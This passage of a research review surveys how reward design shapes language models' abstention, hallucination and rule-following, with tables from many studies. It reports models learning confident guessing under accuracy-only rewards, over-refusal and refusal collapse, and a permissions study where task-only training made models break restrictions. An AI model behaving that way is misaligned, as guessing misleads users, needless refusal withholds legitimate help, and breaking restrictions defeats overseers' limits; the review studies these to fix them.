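| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The safeguard cut every model's errors by at least a third, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so the models would look worse on a leaderboard based on accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5 also scored well below Grok 4 on accuracy, although it made 17 fewer errors per 100 questions. These models date from 2025 and their developers have since released newer ones, so the percentages are a guide to how differently leading systems balance accuracy against avoiding errors, rather than to how each developer's current models perform.

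Telling the models the scoring rule changed their behaviour. When the question offered half credit for abstaining, which is equivalent to deducting 1 point for an error, GPT-5's average score on that scale rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. When Claude was told to guess every time, its accuracy rose from 37 to 46 per cent. It had previously declined 33 per cent of the questions, and could apparently have got about a quarter of those right. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard. They would have done better by never answering, so they were badly overconfident even when told the penalties.

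### Is the scoring really to blame?

Benchmarks reward guessing, but Claude's results are evidence against the stronger claim that they force developers to train for it. Anthropic faced the same leaderboards as other developers and still released a model that declined a third of the questions. OpenAI says in *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, that evaluations encourage guessing but do not directly cause hallucinations.

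*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two explanations besides this one. The first is a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no computable model can be right on every possible input. The proof limits what a model can know, but a model can still decline to answer. The second explanation, training on human preferences, is harder to dismiss. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested scored wrong answers higher when they were not hedged. A developer could therefore rewrite every benchmark and still train with a reward model that scores confident errors above hedged ones.

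Stating the penalty also works better in a test than in a conversation. As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users rarely say how sure they want the model to be. The right confidence threshold also depends on the question, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of a lift. Developers still have to pick values for training, and several groups have measured the effects of different ones.

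### How rewards for accuracy wear abstention away

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small models by reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. They then tested them on unsolvable problems, most of which had a missing or vague condition. Every question ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know. On one set of these problems, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct abstained 30 per cent of the time before training and 8 per cent after it. Any other reply was an error, so the error rate rose from 70 to 92 per cent.

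To remedy this, Shi and colleagues replaced 10 per cent of the training problems with unsolvable versions, for which only abstaining earned the reward. The same model then abstained on 85 per cent of that set. It also abstained on 99 per cent of a set of unanswerable factual questions, up from 9 per cent with ordinary training, although the new training problems were all mathematical. But its accuracy on solvable problems fell from 90 to 85 per cent on a set of school word problems and from 57 to 50 per cent on a set of 40 competition problems. Shi and colleagues report only accuracy for the solvable sets, so the drop could reflect errors or needless refusals. Needless refusals seem likely, because a language model wrote the unsolvable problems, and about 13 per cent of its rewrites in a manually checked sample had failed. Some of those were probably still solvable, and training would have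 rewarded the model for abstaining on them.

The break-even rule predicts the result of an experiment in *KnowRL* (2025), which changed the reward for refusing from positive to −1, the same as for a wrong answer. This lowers the break-even threshold from two thirds to zero. Refusals rose at first because the penalty for errors discouraged guessing. Later they dropped sharply and wrong answers surged, as the model learned that a guess never scored worse than a refusal.

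Rewards meant to improve factuality can have the same flaw. Chen and colleagues' reward for long answers gives no credit to a reply without claims, and nothing for precision to a reply whose only claim is false, so a guess costs nothing there either. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* includes a test on 1,000 SimpleQA questions before and after training Llama 3.1 8B with this method:

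| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.4% | 15.4% | 81.2% |
| After Chen and colleagues' method | 5.2% | 53.4% | 41.4% |

Accuracy rose by half, but errors more than tripled. As with this model's drop on TruthfulQA, the imitation stage may have contributed more to the increase in errors than the reward did.

### Three-way rewards

Wei and colleagues, mostly at Meta, tested whether separating abstentions from errors would prevent this. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO on questions from CRAG, a set of factual questions that comes with retrieved documents, and had a language model judge each answer as right, wrong or an abstention. They kept the rewards for right and wrong answers at 1 and −1 and varied the reward for abstaining. Their scores give the full breakdown, with the threshold from the break-even rule alongside:

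| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 (same as an error) | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The results follow the rule closely. Each increase in the reward for abstaining produced more abstentions, fewer errors and fewer right answers. Raising this reward from −1 to 0 reduced right answers by 3.7 per 100 questions and wrong ones by 20.1. Roughly speaking, the model abstained on questions that a guessing model would have got right only 16 per cent of the time. On MuSiQue, a harder set that requires several steps of reasoning, the ratio was similar but the model lost more right answers. Right answers fell from 26.1 to 15.0 per cent, wrong ones fell from 73.7 to 15.9 per cent, and the model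 abstained on the remaining 69 per cent.

Wei and colleagues recommend a reward of 0 for abstaining because it gave the best score, measured as right answers minus wrong ones. But that score values right answers, wrong answers and abstentions exactly as the recommended reward does, so that reward was always likely to win. If the penalty for an error were 3 points, the reward of 0.5 would score higher, 3.1 to −1.6. The experiment shows that developers can control this trade-off, but it doesn't show which balance they should choose. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same kind of control across several models and datasets, and reports that moderate rewards for abstaining worked best, particularly in larger models.

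Wei and colleagues also sampled 256 answers to each training question, marked the questions the model never got right, and gave it a reward of 1 for abstaining on those. With the three-way reward, this slightly lowered the overall score. They attribute this to the marks, which described what the model knew before training and became outdated as it learned.

### Why full credit for abstaining doesn't silence the model

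The break-even rule implies that the reward in *Train for Truth* should produce a model that never answers, since abstaining is always at least as good as answering. Chen, Asai and colleagues, who designed the reward, relied on the KL penalty to prevent this. In theory, the best policy under such a penalty multiplies each reply's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Right answers and abstentions both have a reward of 1, so their probabilities grow by the same factor, while the probabilities of wrong answers shrink.

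Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70 per cent of the time, answers wrongly 20 per cent of the time, and abstains 10 per cent of the time. If training removes the wrong answers and keeps correct answers and abstentions in the same proportion, the model will be right 87.5 per cent of the time and abstain 12.5 per cent. On an obscure question where it starts with 2 per cent right, 90 per cent wrong and 8 per cent abstentions, it will abstain 80 per cent of the time. The model therefore learns to abstain more mainly on questions it used to get wrong, provided that it sometimes said "I don't know" to begin with.

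The results for Qwen3 8B look like a partial version of this. PopQA contains questions about people and things that are often obscure, and GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The prompts included an instruction to say when unsure.

| Test | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Before | 20.4% | 71.2% | 8.4% |
| PopQA | After | 18.0% | 26.8% | 55.2% |
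| GPQA | Before | 48.8% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPQA | After | 44.2% | 28.3% | 27.5% |

When the researchers told the trained model to guess anyway, it scored 20.6 per cent on PopQA, against 20.2 before training, so it had not lost any knowledge. The approach depends on the KL penalty. When the penalty was too weak, the model got its reward by giving short, uninformative replies.

### Refusing too much

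Error rate alone can be misleading, because a model can lower it by declining to answer. Wei and colleagues compared their method, TruthRL, with R-Tuning, which trains a model by imitation to say "I don't know" to questions it got wrong. They tested both on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unrelated to the training questions. The R-Tuning model got only 6.4 per cent of the problems wrong, compared with 16.3 per cent for the untrained model, but it abstained on 91.3 per cent and got only 2.4 per cent right, down from 83.0 per cent. The TruthRL model got 84.6 per cent right and 12.7 per cent wrong, and abstained on 2.7 per cent.

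Imitation was already known to cause over-refusal. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, describes fully retrained models that refused too much and lost general abilities, problems that were both reduced by training only a small adapter. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) offers a sensible way to measure over-refusal. It splits the test questions into those the original model answered correctly and those it didn't. A good abstaining model still answers the first group and declines the second.

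Reinforcement learning can also fail in this way because of how GRPO compares replies. Suppose a model gives three wrong answers and one "I don't know" to the same question. With TruthRL's rewards, the abstention has an advantage of 1.5. Changing the reward for abstaining to 0.5 or −0.9 leaves the advantage at 1.5, because GRPO cancels the change, as it can cancel a reward's weight. *KARL* (2026) makes this point and adds that groups containing only errors and abstentions dominate what a model learns about abstaining. The model can therefore learn a general habit of abstaining before it learns when to abstain. Once every reply in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing more from that question.

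*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) presents this collapse as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal, because penalising errors sets the right incentive but training may not produce the behaviour it favours. The KL penalty cannot be relied on to reverse the collapse. It is computed from the replies the model actually produces, so its effect fades when the model has almost stopped producing answers. Even the rebuilt KnowRL collapsed into refusals when the team used the released learning rate or skipped the imitation stage.

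Two methods from 2026 adjust the reward for abstaining as training goes on. *TIAR* (2026) sets it at 1 for questions the model always gets wrong, 0 for those it gets right half the time, and −1 for those it always gets right. The break-even point is still 50 per cent, because answering and abstaining both earn 0 on average there, although *TIAR* presents its method as an improvement on TruthRL's fixed threshold of 50 per cent. The method changes how strongly training pushes the model on either side of that point. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which studies models that search for information, also gives a higher reward for refusing questions that the model probably can't answer. It lowers that reward whenever the model refuses more often than expected, which directly counteracts collapse.

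### Answers that state their uncertainty

A model that doesn't know the full answer often knows part of it. When asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, one model gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. The correct date is in autumn, so "sometime in autumn" would have been true and somewhat useful. A test that accepts only the exact date would give that answer no credit.

In longer answers, a model can leave out the details it is unsure of. After training with the reward from *Train for Truth*, Qwen3 8B made 13.6 claims per biography instead of 30.0, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes training a 3-billion-parameter model to follow a refusal with a clarification, which gives the user a possible next step.

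Another option is to have the model state its confidence and to reward it for being accurate about that as well. Damani and colleagues (2025) combined a reward for correctness with a Brier score, which charges the square of the gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). With equal weights, the reward is

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

where $z$ is the outcome and $q$ the stated confidence. Suppose a model's best answer has a 30 per cent chance of being right. If it says 30 per cent, it earns 0.3 − 0.21 = 0.09 on average. If it says 90 per cent, it earns 0.3 − 0.57 = −0.27. Honesty about its doubt pays, and the developers don't have to fix a threshold, because users can decide for themselves whether 30 per cent is good enough.

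The weights still matter. If the Brier term counted double, the honest 30 per cent answer would score 0.3 − 0.42 = −0.12. The model could score 0 instead by giving an answer it knows is wrong and declaring 0 per cent confidence. This is why *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* requires correctness to have the larger weight.

Stated percentages also suit some conversations better than others. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that says "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th." The number is calibrated, but a person would say they didn't know.

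## Do frequent violations at the start make the trade-off harder?

Glaese and colleagues report that their baseline model, the prompted Chinchilla, frequently broke both the helpfulness rules and the correctness rules. They do not conclude that frequent failures at both aims make it harder to improve one without worsening the other, and a search found no experiment that directly varies the starting violation rate. The indirect evidence suggests that frequency matters less than whether the same replies fail at both aims and whether people like the replies that fail.

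### Sparrow's violation rates

The appendix of the Sparrow paper lists how often raters found each rule broken in the dialogues that trained the rule reward model. These are the figures for the helpfulness and correctness rules:

| Rule | Aim | Ratings | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be relevant and receptive | Helpfulness | 914 | 26% |
| Stay on topic | Helpfulness | 850 | 25% |
| Make sense | Helpfulness | 866 | 24% |
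| No repetition | Helpfulness | 959 | 23% |
| Claim no real-world actions | Correctness | 1,435 | 27% |
| Be plausible | Correctness | 932 | 26% |
| No assumptions about the user | Correctness | 1,260 | 25% |
| No medical advice | Correctness | 1,168 | 19% |
| No financial advice | Correctness | 1,013 | 16% |
| No conspiracy theories | Correctness | 734 | 13% |
| No legal advice | Correctness | 1,022 | 8% |

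These rates come from dialogues with many different models, so they are not the baseline's own. Some of those models were later and better, which lowers the rates, but many of the dialogues came from people who were trying to make the model break the rule, which raises them. The researchers left the more harmful rules until later, so the rates for different rules come from different mixtures of models. The number of ratings ranges from 284 for sexual aggression to 4,302 for claims to have feelings.

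Each rate is also the share of dialogues that contain a violation. If a dialogue contains five replies, each with the same independent chance of breaking the rule, a rate of 25 per cent per dialogue corresponds to 5.6 per cent per reply.

The probing results suggest that frequent violations were not harder to remove. Sparrow became harder to provoke on most of the 18 rules that participants probed, but Glaese and colleagues name five on which it did not improve: stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. Those five had an average violation rate of 13 per cent in the training data, compared with 22 per cent for the other 13 rules.

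I would not read much into this comparison, since a rule that the model breaks often leaves more room for improvement.

 

A shortage of data doesn't fully explain the pattern either, though Glaese and colleagues think it held the five rules back. They collected fewer ratings on threats and sexual aggression than on medical advice, yet Sparrow improved on threats and sexual aggression. Nobody probed the four helpfulness rules, so there are no figures for how compliance with them changed. The experiment in which training on preference alone increased rule-breaking can't show whether the starting rate of violations matters, because every version in it started from the same model.

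### What frequency does and does not change

The next few paragraphs are a calculation about an idealised model, not a finding. GRPO compares replies to the same prompt, so it needs some that break a rule and some that follow it. If each of eight replies breaks the rule independently with probability $v$, the chance of getting both kinds is

$$1 - v^8 - (1-v)^8$$

The frequency of violations also affects how far training has to move the model. Suppose training removes every reply that breaks the rule and leaves the others in the same proportions. If a share $s$ of replies followed the rule before, each of those replies becomes $1/s$ times as likely, and the KL divergence from the starting model is $-\ln s$. No other way of removing all the violations gives a smaller divergence.

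| Starting violation rate | Chance that 8 replies include both kinds | KL cost of removing all violations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 25% | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| 95% | 0.34 | 3.00 |

A model that breaks a rule a quarter of the time is easier to teach than one that almost never breaks it, in the sense that nearly every prompt provides a comparison to learn from. Comparisons become scarce again only at very high violation rates, where the KL cost is large too. Frequency is also a poor guide to difficulty in practice. One of the mathematics models that Liu and colleagues trained initially exceeded the length limit on 86 per cent of competition answers, yet brevity was the easier of its two rewards.

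With two rules, the cost depends on how the violations overlap:

| How violations of the two rules overlap | Each broken 25% of the time: replies that follow both | KL cost | Each broken 50% of the time: replies that follow both | KL cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always in the same replies | 75% | 0.29 | 50% | 0.69 |
| Independent | 56% | 0.58 | 25% | 1.39 |
| Never in the same reply | 50% | 0.69 | 0% | Impossible |

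The trade-off is equally hard for a model that breaks both rules in half its replies and neither in the rest, and for one that breaks each rule in a different quarter of its replies. In both cases, half the replies break neither rule. In the bottom right corner, every reply breaks one rule or the other, so training has no good replies to favour.

The KL cost says nothing about whether people will like the replies that remain. If replies that follow the rule have an average helpfulness of $h_f$ and replies that break it have an average of $h_b$, removing the violations changes average helpfulness by

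$$v\,(h_f - h_b)$$

Frequent violations at the start make the trade-off harder if raters like the violations. Suppose raters score rule-breaking replies 0.4 points higher than replies that follow the rule, as they might with treatment instructions for a sprained ankle. Removing the violations then lowers average helpfulness by 0.1 points if the model broke the rule 25 per cent of the time, and by 0.004 points if it broke it 1 per cent of the time. If raters score the violations 0.4 points lower, as they probably would with replies that make no sense, removing them raises average helpfulness by the same amounts, so there is no trade-off and frequent violations leave more room for improvement.

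All this assumes that the violation rate is the same on every prompt. A model could also reach 25 per cent by always breaking the rule on a quarter of prompts and never on the rest. The eight replies to each prompt would then either all break the rule or all follow it, so training could not compare good replies with bad ones. Factual errors often follow this pattern, because a model that doesn't know a fact may get it wrong every time.

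### Conflict rates and joint improvement

In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) tested whether developers can predict a trade-off before training. One of their two predictors is the conflict rate, the share of response pairs that two objectives rank in opposite orders. They exclude pairs that are tied on either objective.

The conflict rate depends on how much the violations overlap, not on how frequent they are. In the earlier example, the model breaks a helpfulness rule and a correctness rule 25 per cent of the time each. If the violations always coincide, any reply that is better on one aim is also better on the other, and the conflict rate is zero. If they never coincide, two replies can differ on both aims only when one breaks the helpfulness rule and the other breaks the correctness rule, so the conflict rate is 100 per cent.

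The other predictor is the correlation between the starting model's scores on the two objectives. Tsoi and Dönmez measured it by having the model answer a set of prompts and scoring each answer on both objectives.

They then trained models with MODPO, a version of DPO for two objectives. It uses pairs of replies ranked for helpfulness and adjusts the training signal according to a reward model for the second objective. The loss is $-\log\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the same function that turns score differences into probabilities in the Bradley-Terry formula, and

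$$z = \frac{1}{w}\big(\beta d - (1-w)\,m\big)$$

Here $w$ is the weight on helpfulness, $d$ is how much more strongly the policy favours the more helpful reply than the starting model does, and $m$ is that reply's score on the second objective minus the other reply's. With $w$ at 0.5 and $m$ at 1, $\beta d$ has to exceed 0.5 before $z$ is positive, so training pushes hard towards the more helpful reply. If $m$ is −1, because the other reply scores higher on the second objective, $z$ starts at 1 and the push is weaker.

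Tsoi and Dönmez used HelpSteer, which people rated, and UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 rated. Helpfulness was always one of the two objectives. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, scored the trained models' answers to 400 prompts.

| Second objective | Conflict rate | Correlation at the start | Weights at which both scores improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer: correctness | 2.7% | 0.98 | All |
| HelpSteer: coherence | 6.7% | 0.91 | All |
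| HelpSteer: complexity | 20.2% | 0.10 | 2 of 5 |
| HelpSteer: longer replies | 22.6% | −0.16 | Only 0.9 |
| HelpSteer: shorter replies | 77.4% | 0.16 | None |
| UltraFeedback: instruction-following | 16.4% | 0.88 | None |
| UltraFeedback: honesty | 18.1% | 0.85 | None |
| UltraFeedback: truthfulness | 19.2% | 0.81 | None |

On HelpSteer, the predictors worked well. Giving helpfulness a weight of only 0.1 raised correctness from 0.636 to 0.706 and helpfulness from 0.621 to 0.702. Oddly, a weight of 0.8 raised helpfulness less, to 0.668. This is most likely because the two scores measure nearly the same thing, since ArmoRM was trained partly on HelpSteer's nearly identical ratings for the two aims. The low conflict rate therefore shows only that raters' opinions on the two aims rarely diverge, and doesn't establish that helpful answers are rarely false.

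Tsoi and Dönmez trained for shorter replies with a helpfulness weight of 0.4. Despite a high conflict rate, the average reply shrank from 202 words to 84, while helpfulness stayed about the same (0.621 before and 0.628 after).

On UltraFeedback, the predictors failed. The correlations were high and the conflict rates moderate, yet training lowered the score on the second objective at every weight. Much of this came from the way the models wrote. Trained to improve on truthfulness and helpfulness, they produced answers of about 600 to 820 words, up from 234, and most answers repeated themselves. Tsoi and Dönmez generated the answers again with a penalty on repetition and a ban on repeating any run of four tokens:

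| UltraFeedback, truthfulness pair | Helpfulness | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.430 | 0.602 |
| Trained models, all weights | 0.409 to 0.463 | 0.419 to 0.507 |
| Starting model, repetition limited | 0.442 | 0.595 |
| Trained models, repetition limited | 0.543 to 0.553 | 0.543 to 0.574 |

The apparent conflict disappeared completely for honesty and instruction-following, and both scores ended above the starting model's. Truthfulness, the objective closest to correctness, still ended 0.02 to 0.05 below its starting point, while helpfulness rose by about 0.1. That looks like a small but real trade-off, although the trained models' answers were still more than twice as long as the starting model's, and ArmoRM does not check facts. Each result also comes from a single training run.

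The trade-off was harder for the UltraFeedback model, which started with a lower helpfulness score than the HelpSteer model. But the two also differed in their base model, their data and who had rated the data, so the lower starting score may not be the reason.

Tsoi and Dönmez changed the conflict rate by retraining the second objective's reward model on only the conflicting pairs or only the others. For instruction-following, with a helpfulness weight of 0.1, training on the conflicting pairs left the instruction-following score about where it started (0.511, from 0.509) and lowered helpfulness from 0.432 to 0.412. Training on the other pairs raised helpfulness to 0.451 and lowered instruction-following to 0.475. This looks like the expected effect of conflict, but the two sets also differed in size, and the models' answers averaged 212 and 676 words.

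Conflicting pairs can also be useful. In *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) developed a way to choose which pairs to label, and for which objective, on a fixed budget. When they excluded pairs on which objectives conflicted, average reward fell in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. One explanation is that a policy's preference cannot match both labels on such a pair, so the policy can always learn from at least one of them.

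By contrast, Shen and colleagues' model got much worse when they trained it on contradictory pairs. The difference is probably that they pooled the pairs, whereas Vu and colleagues kept a separate training signal for each objective and combined the signals with a method designed for conflicts. On HelpSteer, Vu and colleagues' method improved both helpfulness and correctness for the largest model, while the methods they compared it with mostly gained on complexity and verbosity and lost on helpfulness or correctness. However, the differences in average reward there were tiny (69.55 against 69.46 for choosing labels at random).

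### Interference inside a reward model

Two aims might also interfere because one network has to learn both. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) looked for this in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, with harmlessness instead of correctness as the second aim. They trained 54 small reward models, based on GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on Anthropic's public comparisons. A third learned only from the helpfulness data, a third only from the harmlessness data, and a third from both.

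The mixed models averaged about 61 per cent on tests of harmlessness, compared with 71 per cent for the harmlessness-only models. They did about as well as the helpfulness-only models on tests of helpfulness, averaging 50 per cent to the latter's 51. Some of the loss on harmlessness was a sensible compromise. In two tests, the right choice was to answer a legitimate request. The mixed models chose the answer 58 and 64 per cent of the time, compared with 12 and 6 per cent for the harmlessness-only models.

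Tanwar and Atanasova also measured how much of the specialised models' abilities the mixed models retained. Of the test cases that at least one specialised model got right, the mixed models got 57 per cent right on helpfulness tests and 62 per cent on harmlessness tests. This standard is demanding because it compares one model with the combined successes of two, including answers that were right by chance.

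The researchers also looked inside the networks and identified the neurons, or individual computing units, that were most active for each aim. About half of these were the same in the helpfulness and harmlessness models, compared with about 30 per cent expected by chance. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed models cut accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests, while switching off neurons specific to one aim cut it by little more than a point at most. When the researchers copied the shared neurons' activity into a mixed model, activity from the helpfulness model and activity from the harmlessness model tended to push its harmlessness judgements in opposite directions, but there was almost no such pattern on helpfulness tests.

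Frequent violations at the start could plausibly make the trade-off harder, but the study can't show whether this happens with correctness. All three kinds of model scored between 27 and 33 per cent on a factuality test where guessing would score 25 per cent. The researchers also didn't vary how often a model failed at the start.

### Facts the model does not know

The closest thing to such a test is research on facts that a model always gets wrong. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) trained Google's PaLM 2-S to imitate correct answers to short factual questions. They varied the share of unknown facts in the training data while keeping the amount of data the same. To find out what the model already knew, they asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples and sampled many answers. They counted a fact as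 unknown if the model never answered correctly.

Unknown facts did little harm if the researchers stopped training when performance on a separate set of questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data. At that point the model had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones, and leaving the unknown ones out made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned everything, and the more unknown facts the data contained, the worse it did on new questions. The table shows its accuracy after training on only one kind of question:

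| Training questions, by how the model did on them beforehand | Test accuracy, stopped early | Test accuracy, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Its top answer was always right | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Its top answer was sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| It was never right | 37.5% | 25.8% |

Gekhman and colleagues fitted a linear equation to these effects. Predicted accuracy is 36.9 per cent, plus 7.3 points times the share of the data made up of known facts the model has learned, minus 8.3 points times the share made up of unknown facts it has learned. If half the data is known and half unknown, predicted accuracy is about 40.6 per cent when the model has learned only the known facts and 36.4 per cent when it has also learned the unknown ones.

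The best training questions were those the model sometimes got right. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the training signal is strongest when some replies succeed and others fail. But imitation training doesn't compare replies, so the reason may be different.

The damage also depends on the training method. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and found that learning unknown facts lowered accuracy on facts the model had known by about 15 points. They reduced the drop to about 2 points with self-distillation, which penalises the model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself, much as a KL penalty does, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts.

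The kind of new fact mattered more than the number. When Kaplan and colleagues taught a model invented facts about places with realistic names, it began to make mistakes about real places. Even a million new facts did almost no harm when the names were random strings of characters. They conclude that new facts interfere with old ones that the model represents in a similar way.

The researchers also trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on 15,000 ordinary instructions, which is closer to how developers train an assistant. They had a judge model compare the quality of Qwen's replies, and they tested Qwen on facts it had known before this training.

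| Training | Replies preferred by the judge | Accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Standard imitation | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Only the attention layers | 47.2% | 86.0% |

With standard imitation, the judge rated the replies more highly but the model became less accurate, while self-distillation improved both measures. All the versions started from the same model, so its initial failures cannot explain why one method led to a trade-off and the other did not. The exact figures are less comparable because the two measures come from different points in training, but this is still the clearest evidence that the starting point does not by itself determine whether a trade-off occurs.

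Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found something similar with reinforcement learning. They trained Llama 2 7B on trivia questions with a reward of 2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. Abstaining also earned −3 in the first version, but 0 in the second. By the break-even rule, answering has the higher expected reward at any confidence in the first version, but only above 60 per cent in the second. Although both models started with the same gaps in their knowledge, the first guessed more as questions became less familiar, while the second abstained more.

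Kang and colleagues then turned to biographies and plot summaries, with a reward model that predicted 2 points for each true fact and −3 for each false one. If a reward model's training data contains true statements that the model cannot verify, the model learns to give high scores to unfamiliar claims in general. This happened when the researchers trained theirs on replies from GPT-3.5. They avoided the problem by training it on replies from Llama 2 7B, the model it was built on, whose statements about unfamiliar subjects were mostly wrong.

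In biographies, 47 per cent of claims were true after imitation training, 53 per cent after reinforcement learning with the GPT-3.5-based reward model, and 64 per cent with the more cautious reward model. For plot summaries, the figures were 45, 54 and 80 per cent. The cautious model made at least as many true claims as the imitation-trained model, so its higher accuracy did not come simply from saying less. Asked about the television show *Sam and Friends*, the imitation-trained model invented a small yellow dog, while the cautious model described short films featuring puppets. The evaluation did not include user ratings of helpfulness.

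These experiments mostly tested what models could recall, a criticism that *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) makes of earlier work in the field. A model that can search, as Sparrow could, can answer correctly without having learned the fact, so its early errors may be easier to fix.

### What a direct test would need

One experiment shows that a fairly high failure rate at the start need not force a trade-off. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) describes training a model to do tasks under restricted permissions. The starting model completed its task without breaking the restrictions in 72.9 per cent of attempts. Training it only to complete tasks lowered this rate to 25.0 per cent, while adding a penalty for violations raised it to 91.7 per cent. The model trained with the penalty also did more authorised work than the starting model.

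That model at first failed about a quarter of the time, roughly the rate for many of Sparrow's rules, and it improved in both respects. But a program could check for violations, and every task had a solution that followed the rules. A dialogue model, however, may lack the facts it needs to give an answer that is both true and useful.

To isolate the effect of the starting rate, researchers would need copies of one model that differed only in how often they broke a helpfulness rule and a correctness rule, perhaps 5, 25 and 50 per cent of the time. They could produce some of these differences with prompts, such as the less safe one that Glaese and colleagues used. At each rate, they would need some copies that mostly broke both rules in the same replies and others that mostly broke them in different replies. They would then train every copy with the same questions, rewards and KL penalty, and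 compare helpfulness at the same level of correctness. Comparing how much each copy improved would be misleading, because the worst ones would have the most room to improve. People would also have to check the answers against outside sources, since a reward model that scores helpfulness and correctness almost identically could hide the trade-off.
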